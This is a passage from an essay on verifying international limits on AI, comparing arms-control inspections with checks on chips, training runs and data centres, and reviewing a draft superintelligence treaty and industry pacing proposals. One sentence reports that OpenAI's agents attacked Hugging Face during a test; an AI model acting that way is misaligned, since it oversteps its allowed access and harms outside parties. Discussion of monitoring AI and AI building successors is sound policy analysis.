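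Few governments would let an inspector read the software anyway, because it would show which signals a battery responds to and therefore how to deceive it. Nuclear command software could show an enemy how to stop a country from retaliating. Coe and Vaynman describe a trade-off between proving compliance and exposing secrets, which is about as severe here as it can be because states keep these systems more secret than almost anything else.

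Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban on autonomous weapons, proposed a partial solution in 2013. A state would keep sealed records of the human decision behind each attack and give outsiders a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. After a disputed attack, investigators could open the record and use the code to check that it was unaltered. This might expose a state that had removed people from the decision altogether. But a record can show only that someone pressed a key, not whether that person understood why they were doing so.

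Armies could test their officers more directly by planting errors in exercises. If officers approve 95 out of 100 false targets, they don't meaningfully control the system, even if the rules formally put them in charge. A government could publish the results or share them privately with its rival. The rival couldn't verify them, and few armies would want to admit to a bad score, but the army would at least learn whether its own safeguard worked.

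### Whether unverified promises matter

Defenders of such promises argue that they change what armed forces plan, buy and practise. For example, an officer who opposes automating a launch system can quote the president. In a related argument, RSIS points out that four of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty voted against the nuclear resolution even though it could not bind them, which suggests they thought it would still create expectations.

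Sceptics answer that promises about how to fight are least reliable in war, and the history of submarines supports them. In the 1930s all the main naval powers accepted a rule that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before its passengers and crew were safe. The rule affected doctrine, and the US Navy trained its captains to follow it. But within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Surfacing to warn a ship endangered the submarine, and Japan had just shown that it would not show restraint.

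Poison gas is the usual counterexample. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use but did not provide for inspections, and the main armies in Europe did not gas each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, although they had large stocks. This was probably mostly because they feared retaliation. Japan, which had not ratified the protocol, used gas in China, which could not retaliate with gas.

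The nuclear promise has a better chance of lasting than the submarine rule did. A government gives up little by keeping a person in charge of the final decision, and an accidental launch would endanger its own country first. But because governments give up so little, the promise probably changes little. No government has said it wants a machine to make that decision. AI is more likely to be used for early warning and advice, which the 2024 statement does not limit.

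The Shenzhen understanding could be much harder to keep. In a war over Taiwan, both sides would jam radio links, and a drone that needs a person's approval is useless once its link fails. A commander who followed the rule would lose drones to the enemy, and neither side could tell whether the other was following it. Under that pressure, the understanding would probably fail, or officers would define "major" and "involved" so loosely that they never had to break it.

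Such a commitment might still do some good before a war if either government wrote it into its own rules. The first opportunity in the United States is the new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June aim to preserve human judgment and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress had not passed either by late November, according to Frudd. An American law would not need China's consent, and American courts and congressional committees could investigate places closed to Chinese inspectors.

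## What earlier arms control treaties verified, and how

Governments have checked each other's promises about weapons for more than fifty years, and most of those promises limited something physical. Outsiders can count missile silos and weigh plutonium, but they can't see who makes the decisions in a command post. How well verification worked depended on what governments chose to limit and how much they let inspectors see.

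### Counting silos from space

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, restricted missile defences. Neither allowed inspectors, so each side relied on its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) attributes the lack of inspectors to Soviet fears of espionage. Mauricio Baker did this study as a contractor for OpenAI and later led the 2025 study on verifying AI agreements.

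Silos suited satellite monitoring because they take many months to dig and cannot be moved. Satellites also exposed a violation in 1983, when American analysts spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. Moscow denied the violation for six years before admitting it.

The 1972 US-Soviet freeze limited missile launchers but not warheads. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each, adding thousands without breaking the agreement. A treaty that counted data centres would have the same weakness, since a satellite picture of a building doesn't show how many chips are inside or how good they are.

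### Inspectors at missile bases

The Soviets accepted inspectors fifteen years later. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two governments gave each other lists of where all these missiles were, and inspectors checked the lists. The two sides destroyed more than 2,600 missiles.

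Each country also sent 30 people to live beside a missile factory in the other. They watched the fence and examined anything leaving the factory that was large enough to contain a banned missile, but they never went inside. They usually used tape measures and scales, and occasionally an X-ray scanner. Something similar might work at a chip factory, where monitors would need to know how many chips came out but not how the factory made them.

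The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Baker says Russia had begun developing about five years earlier. Five years after the accusation, Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of these missiles, so Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was good enough. That seems fair, but detecting the violation didn't bring Russia back into compliance, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

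New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that an earlier treaty, START I, assigned a number of warheads to each launcher. Under New START, inspectors instead chose a missile at random and counted its warheads. The hosts opened the front of the missile but draped a soft cover over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design.

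Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make 18 inspections a year, and both used all 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By 2012 they had also exchanged more than 2,300 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons. These declarations made the inspections much more useful, because each side had to list what was at every base and a single visit could prove the list false.

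Choosing missiles at random gave inspectors a good chance of detecting cheating with only a few visits. Up to ten of the yearly inspections took place at bases with deployed weapons. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten. If inspectors made all ten visits and opened one missile on each, they would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one violation in the first year, and an 88% chance over two years.

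Chips would suit this kind of inspection, since inspectors could ask to see randomly chosen serial numbers. But a chip in its declared place could be doing permitted or forbidden work, unlike a warhead on a missile, which has only one purpose.

### A bomb's worth of plutonium

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, almost every state without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because getting enough weapon-usable material is the hardest part of making a bomb.

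Inspectors check a nuclear plant much as an auditor checks a bank. They take the amount of material at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what is there now. With seals and cameras, they don't have to measure everything again on each visit. They measure many containers roughly to catch someone who has emptied a few, and a random sample precisely to catch someone who has taken a little from each of many.

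The accounts never balance exactly, so the agency has to decide how large a gap matters. It uses a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material that the agency cannot rule out being enough for a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* quotes the definition from the agency's glossary. The amount is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. Critics say a competent designer could make a bomb with between an eighth and a half of these amounts.

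The agency also has to detect a missing significant quantity in time. Its goal is to do so within one month if the material is nearly ready for a weapon, three months if it is in spent fuel, and a year if it needs further enrichment. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the cautious assumption behind them, that the state has already built and tested everything else a weapon needs. Even so, critics think some of the periods are too long, because modern centrifuges enrich uranium much faster than older equipment did.

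This method is less reliable at large plants. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without anyone cheating. Chips don't pose this problem because they can be counted individually.

Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under these safeguards. States that wanted a bomb built secret plants instead. Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and outsiders learned how far the work had got only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The inspectors had checked the declared sites, as their agreements required. The negotiators had assumed that intelligence services would find any secret plants, and that most states couldn't build the whole chain of plants they would need.

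In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency approved the Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to declare more of their nuclear industry, including factories that make centrifuges. Inspectors can go almost anywhere in the country, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to test for traces of nuclear material. In Iran, they found unexplained uranium particles this way at three undeclared sites.

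Baker knows of no major failure under the protocol, but very few states have tested it. It is also slow. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that in 2024 the agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of 137 states. It was still checking for undeclared activities in another 61. Inspectors still depend heavily on intelligence services to tell them where to look.

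Detecting a violation doesn't help if governments can't agree on how to respond. In 1992, the International Atomic Energy Agency's first inspections in North Korea indicated that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Years of diplomacy followed, but North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

### Searching a factory without learning its secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 had to cover thousands of ordinary factories that handle chemicals usable in weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague visit declared plants. They also watched members destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The United States was the last to finish, in 2023.

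Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, including undeclared sites, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The convention's 41-member council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours of the request. But the accused state may keep the inspectors outside the site's perimeter, where they can watch the exits, for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country.

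Chemical companies feared that inspections would expose their formulas, so the negotiators added rules known as managed access. The hosts may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may let inspectors choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. They may also limit sample analysis to testing for particular banned chemicals, and inspectors can set their instruments to ignore everything else. If the hosts hide something, they must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not being used to violate the treaty.

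Chemical weapons inspection is probably the best precedent for inspecting a data centre, whose owner could allow an instrument that reveals only the answer to one agreed question. The confidential checking devices that Baker and colleagues propose would work this way. The chemical inspectors had an easier job, though, because a sample either contains sarin or doesn't, and nobody has an equally simple test for a forbidden training run.

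No government requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that requests one looks foolish if inspectors find nothing, and it can expect a request for an inspection in return. The four or five days before inspectors get in may also be enough to clean a small laboratory. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) concluded that its government had used sarin again in 2017. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stocks. Less than six months later, someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

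### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so a member that suspected another of violating it could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its germ weapons programme, hiding part of it behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

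In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and American officials suspected the real cause but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only from defectors, starting with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989.

Diplomats later spent more than six years drafting an inspection system for biological weapons, which the United States rejected in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheating and expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. The first claim was at least plausible, because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, its operators can clean it within hours, and a hidden vial is enough to start again.

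A finished AI model is as easy to hide and multiply as the contents of that vial, but training a leading one is more like producing plutonium. Inspectors would therefore be much more likely to detect the training than to find the model afterwards.

### Chips compared with fissile material

Inspectors did best when they could count objects, knew what quantity mattered, had time to raise the alarm before a cheating state could gain a military advantage, and could protect the host country's secrets. Chips meet some of these conditions better than fissile material (uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion) and others much worse.

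| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Over 200,000 significant quantities under IAEA safeguards | Computing power equal to about 17 million H100s, more than tripling each year |
| Civilian use | Mostly power stations and research | Almost every industry |
| Copying the product | Every bomb needs its own material | One training run can yield any number of copies |
| Speed of change | Plutonium's significant quantity has been 8 kg since the 1970s | Better methods keep reducing the computing a given ability needs |
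| Traces | Radiation, and particles that inspectors can find later | Heat and power use, which stop when the chips do |

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips, which makes the large number of chips more manageable. They would have to check about 2,900 chips from a declared million to have a 90% chance of noticing that 800 were missing. If 800 were missing from ten million, they would have to check about 29,000. Baker also notes that far fewer companies can make advanced chips than can mine uranium or run a nuclear plant.

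A significant quantity is harder to define for chips. Eight kilograms of plutonium might make a bomb whether a thief keeps it for a week or a year, but a smaller set of chips can do the same work if it has longer. Suppose a treaty aims to prevent secret training runs of C operations, each chip does r useful operations a second, and every inspection would expose a hidden cluster. If the inspectors come every T seconds, the smallest cluster that matters has

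N = C/(rT) chips.

If C is the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and r is 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is an H100 at 40% of its full speed, then N is about 9,600 chips with monthly inspections and about 800 with yearly ones. Inspectors who come less often therefore have to find smaller clusters. If better methods also halved the required computing every year, 800 chips would shrink to 100 in three years. A treaty's designers would have to keep revising this number, while nuclear inspectors have used the same equivalent figure for decades.

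Late detection is a much bigger problem for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a trained model can be copied. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, took them apart and then let IAEA inspectors check its uranium accounts against what remained. Inspectors could not use a similar check to confirm that a government had deleted every copy of a model. A timely warning therefore has to come before training ends.

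### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

Some researchers think these differences make nuclear arms control a poor guide for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards. No comparable measurement shows in advance that an AI system will do harm. Researchers are studying what happens inside these systems, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

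The comparison with nuclear arms control is also weakened by the fact that governments negotiated nuclear inspections after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis had made the danger clear. Baker accepts that some dangers from AI are more speculative and that governments will probably tolerate less cost and intrusion to prevent them.

He replies that much of the procedure would work for other objects. Numbered items, tamper-evident seals, random samples, covers over secret parts and the duty to declare don't depend on radiation. Declarations are useful even when a state lies, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. For example, Syria told the IAEA that it had bought a mineral called barite to shield radiation rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. This contradiction helped to expose a secret reactor project.

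Baker also argues that governments can start small. The IAEA first inspected only research reactors, and Moscow and Washington opened their medium-range missile bases to each other before their long-range ones. In the IAEA's early years, most governments would have rejected surprise inspections as a violation of sovereignty. But it took about three decades, and the shock of discovering Iraq's secret nuclear program, to get from those first inspections to the Additional Protocol, whereas AI developers now release better models every few months.

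The reply is convincing for chips but much weaker for models. Inspectors counting warheads never had to judge how dangerous each one was. Negotiators could borrow most of the nuclear procedure for a treaty limiting hardware, but a treaty limiting what models can do would also need software tests, for which Baker himself finds no obvious nuclear precedent.

### After New START

The most developed system of mutual inspection between great powers no longer exists. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, and Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States withheld its own data in response.

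New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, without verification. Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but never accepted it. One of his officials, Thomas DiNanno, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported in December that negotiations on a successor had not begun with Russia or China.

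The limits outlasted the inspections for a while. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, American officials saw no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though they thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. They could judge this from satellites and other intelligence because they had watched the same forces for decades, but they have no such record for Chinese data centres.

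The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's nuclear sites soon. It suggests "cooperative technical means", in which countries would agree to let each other count missiles and bombers by satellite. This is a reasonable approach to nuclear weapons while relations are bad. Applied to AI, it would return verification to where it was in 1972, because analysts could count buildings but would have to guess what was inside them.

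Two of China's positions on nuclear weapons could also obstruct an AI treaty. In 2024 Beijing broke off nuclear talks with Washington over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, so it could well make AI inspections depend on the same disputes. China has about 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and Kang reports that Beijing insists they cut substantially before it accepts any limits. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so it could make the same argument about chips.

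China has never let foreigners count its nuclear weapons, but it has admitted international inspectors to its chemical plants for more than 25 years. Companies own those plants, and they also own most of the data centres that matter for AI. American negotiators might get further by asking Beijing to extend the inspections it already accepts in the chemical industry to data centres than by asking for a new version of New START.

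## What a treaty on advanced AI would limit

Neither the United States nor China has proposed a limit on advanced AI for inspectors to check. The main options are to cap the size of training runs, restrict the number and location of chips, require testing before deployment, ban certain capabilities or uses, limit the pace of automated AI research, and set security requirements for model weights. A treaty would probably have to combine several of these, because each leaves a large gap on its own.

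### What each limit would miss

A cap on training runs would stop developers from getting a much stronger model just by using more chips. Developers know roughly how much computing a run will take before they start it, so a government could refuse permission in time. But models also improve through better methods and data, so Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects progress to continue even under a cap below what developers commonly use today.

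A limit on chips would also affect finished models, because a country with fewer chips can run fewer copies of an AI hacker or an AI researcher. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which would block large training runs by keeping chips from developers or through controls on the hardware. However, counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, and China would probably not accept a freeze at today's numbers because it would lock in the American advantage.

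Tests before release could keep a dangerous model from the public, but they come too late to prevent accidents inside the company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule about release would not have stopped them. Dario Amodei now wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

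Bans on capabilities or uses target the harm most directly. However, nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, and the ability to find flaws in a power grid's software is useful for both attacking and repairing it. A ban on uses would also be as hard to verify as a promise to keep humans in control of weapons.

A limit on automated AI research would slow how quickly AI systems could build their successors. Inspectors would have to distinguish an AI improving a training method from one fixing ordinary software, even though both are writing code.

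A duty to protect model weights would keep the strongest models from criminals and terrorists, which both powers should want. It would not restrain the models' owners or affect weights that developers publish. Compliance would also take a lot of work. Diario TI reports that Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned for years that superintelligence could kill everyone. The proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), includes a draft text and a commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades,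 while people kept using existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this doesn't exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The limits are in FLOP:

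| Threshold | Rule above it | Time to reach it on 1,000 H100s | On 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Training needs approval and monitoring | 7 hours | 18 days |
| 10²³ | No post-training | 3 days | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ | No training | 29 days | 5 years |

The times are based on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% utilisation, so each chip does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a day. A run of 10²⁴ operations then takes about 29,000 chip-days. Scher and colleagues assume a faster number format and 50% utilisation, which cuts the time on 16 chips from five years to two.

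The draft treaty would ban training AI models above a tenth of the EU's computing threshold for systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as much computing as the draft would allow. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models but could not train them much further.

For a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computation required. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an agreed list. The coalition could make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

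Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and provide about a millionth of the world's AI compute. Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would still count until inspectors had watched their destruction.

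The 16-chip limit works well for the ban on large training runs, since a banned run would take two to five years on 16 chips and few cheats would wait that long. But 16 undeclared chips could pass the post-training limit of 10²³ operations in six months, or in about ten weeks on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. This is a serious gap because post-training now takes about half of the computing at OpenAI and Anthropic.

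### How better methods erode the limits

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. The table shows how many chips it would take to match, in 29 days, what a run of 10²⁴ operations produces today. The last column assumes progress is twice as fast.

| Years from now | Threefold progress a year | Sixfold progress a year |
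|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 333 | 167 |
| 2 | 111 | 28 |
| 3 | 37 | 5 |
| 4 | 12 | 1 |

An undeclared cluster of 16 chips could therefore do the job after 3.8 years at the slower rate, or 2.3 years at the faster one. A run of 10²² operations, which nobody would need permission for, would be enough after 4.2 years at the slower rate, or 2.6 years at the faster one. The coalition could keep lowering its thresholds, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

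Progress under a treaty would probably be slower than in the past, because researchers test many new methods on large clusters. It could also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computing by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

The draft therefore also restricts research. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. A technical body would decide which research to ban and which only to monitor. Members could not fund, publish or teach the banned research. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

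Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could watch that many people, but a small group with a new idea and ordinary computers might escape notice. American courts might also object. The draft's main precedent is a 1946 law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this secrecy rule violates free speech.

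### Violations and ambiguous findings

An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would govern the coalition by consensus. The technical body would do the daily work. Its director could change a threshold immediately if delay were dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Council could then order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI facilities.

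This procedure is seriously flawed because the Council needs consensus, so China or the United States could veto a surprise inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The draft also lets any member take Protective Actions, which can include force, on "credible evidence" and without the Council's consent. Other members could therefore still attack a great power they suspected of cheating after it had vetoed an inspection.

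Using force would also be legally doubtful. Scher and colleagues appeal to Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article covers self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model isn't one. They would also allow strikes on countries that never joined the treaty.

Penalties could start with the loss of membership benefits. Only members could buy AI chips from the coalition or run large clusters, so the coalition could stop supplying a violator. Chips last only a few years, so this would hurt most countries before long. It would hurt the United States less, and also China if it made its own chips. Finke assumes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

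Many findings would be ambiguous. Suppose Chinese inspectors notice that a data centre in Texas with 100,000 H100s used 8% more electricity in July than its declared work required. The operator blames a heatwave, but 8,000 chips working secretly for a month could do more than eight times the computing the draft allows for a training run. Five days may be too short to establish the cause. The research rules would cause similar disputes, since a more efficient way to train a medical model may also work for a general one.

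The draft's best provision requires chips to stay off while inspectors can't establish what they are being used for. Switching them off costs money, but the owner can switch them on again if the suspicion proves wrong. A missile strike based on the same evidence could start a war, even if the suspicion arose from something as minor as a faulty air conditioner. The rule also gives operators a reason to keep good records.

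### Leaving the agreement

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until the dangers have passed. Their suggested conditions include a field of alignment research with years of success and wide agreement among experts that its methods work on superintelligence. Finke examined treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that set specific conditions for ending entirely. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development.

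States would also want to be able to leave the treaty in an emergency, such as a non-member catching up. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. Members could then respond before a non-member overtook them.

A four-month notice period offers less protection against a member that leaves with its chips, and it helps only if inspectors stay until the period ends. A country with a million H100s could in principle do 10²⁴ operations in 42 minutes. If it stopped complying on the day it gave notice, it could do about 4,000 times as much before the four months were up.

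To limit this danger in advance, the draft would let the Council cap the yearly production of AI chips and would require both powers to approve any sale of chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying the world's AI chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected the idea because people would lose the AI services they already use.

### Slowing down without a ban

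People inside the AI industry have mostly asked for less. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, of leading AI companies such as Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026). They mainly asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026), but did not ask for a slowdown.

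AI companies want help slowing down because they face a prisoner's dilemma (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September and later complained that it could not tell whether its competitors were following comparable standards. Also in September, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework themselves, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

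In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an arrangement with authoritarian states. He wrote that this did not mean halting training, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

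On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for binding laws. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Amodei prefers limits on capability to limits on computing, so that regulators could stop a model that crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety, but he gives no numbers for the threshold. Anthropic has delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

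OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would rise as safety methods improve. To pass the first limit, a developer would have to show that people could still monitor the model. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a violator. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The scientists' red lines of 2024 are easier to understand but have no agreed tests.

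Mutual testing would demand less of governments. Washington and Beijing could agree on a set of tests, run them on their own companies' models before release and exchange the results. Neither would have to reveal model weights, and each would learn which dangers the other takes seriously. A government could still hide a bad result, and the tests would not limit anything unless both agreed to hold back models that failed.

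None of these proposals gives China much reason to join. Amodei wants to keep export controls and the American lead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* called his plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. If only American companies observed the 60-to-90-day wait, and it delayed their next models by that long, each wait could shorten a six-to-eight-month lead by a quarter to a half. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly by imitating American models.

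Domestic critics distrust the AI companies. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that evaluators have not received the full access they were promised because companies want to protect their intellectual property. States refuse inspectors for much the same reason. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligence permanently.

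### Objections to strict limits

Strict limits would deprive the world of some of AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a halt of decades might lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. Scher and colleagues reply that existing models and specialised medical AI would remain, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the loss. Their argument holds only if a halt would remove much of the risk, not just postpone it. Amodei's first essay gives some support for thinking it would. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Researchers could therefore make progress on safety without training stronger ones. Both sides are guessing about whether researchers need two years or several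 decades.

A treaty could also concentrate power, because two governments would supervise the world's AI chips and keep track of AI researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. That is a danger only if people can control such a system, which Scher and colleagues doubt. They argue more convincingly that governments could restrict the treaty's powers to narrow purposes and require several countries to approve their use.

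Cheaters might gain an advantage if everyone else stopped. The low limit reduces this risk, because a secret cluster of 1,000 chips would need about eight years for a run 100 times the limit. But a cheater could take an existing model and pass the limit on post-training in three days. Scher and colleagues rely partly on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum, and on the cheater's own fear of building something it can't control, though a government without that fear would be the most likely to cheat.

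The last objection to limiting computing power is that it is a poor measure of danger. A small model trained for hacking may do more harm than a large one that writes essays, and developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but point out that inspectors can measure computing power before a model exists. A treaty could use both measures by requiring tests for models above a set amount of computing power and letting developers go further only with those that pass.

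The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be harder to police now than when they wrote it. In 2025 they thought that running existing models would not obviously speed up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps to build its successors. If he is right, a treaty would also have to control what existing models are used for, which Scher and colleagues expected to require more invasive checks.

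## Checking what declared data centres compute

Suppose an AI company tells foreign inspectors that its 10,000 H100s spent 29 days on a single training run of 10²⁵ operations. Baker and colleagues divide checking such a claim into four subgoals. The inspectors have to establish that the run happened as described, that the model and its training data comply with the treaty, that the chips did no other large job, and that nobody is doing forbidden work in a hidden data centre. Instruments inside the declared data centre can help with the first three, while the last depends on searches elsewhere, whistleblowers and intelligence services.

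A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of the four checks. If inspectors have a 90% chance of exposing a false description but only a 20% chance of noticing an extra job, the treaty has about a 20% chance of catching a violation. Baker and colleagues therefore want several layers of technology that back each other up: security features in the chips, recorders on the network, and sensors such as power meters. Inspectors must compare the records from all of these with what the computers really did, and the simplest way is to repeat part of the work.

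### Re-running a sample

Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. The operator can give the inspectors a hash of each checkpoint and of the code and data that led to it. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string. The inspectors learn nothing about the model from the hashes, but the operator can't later substitute a different record.

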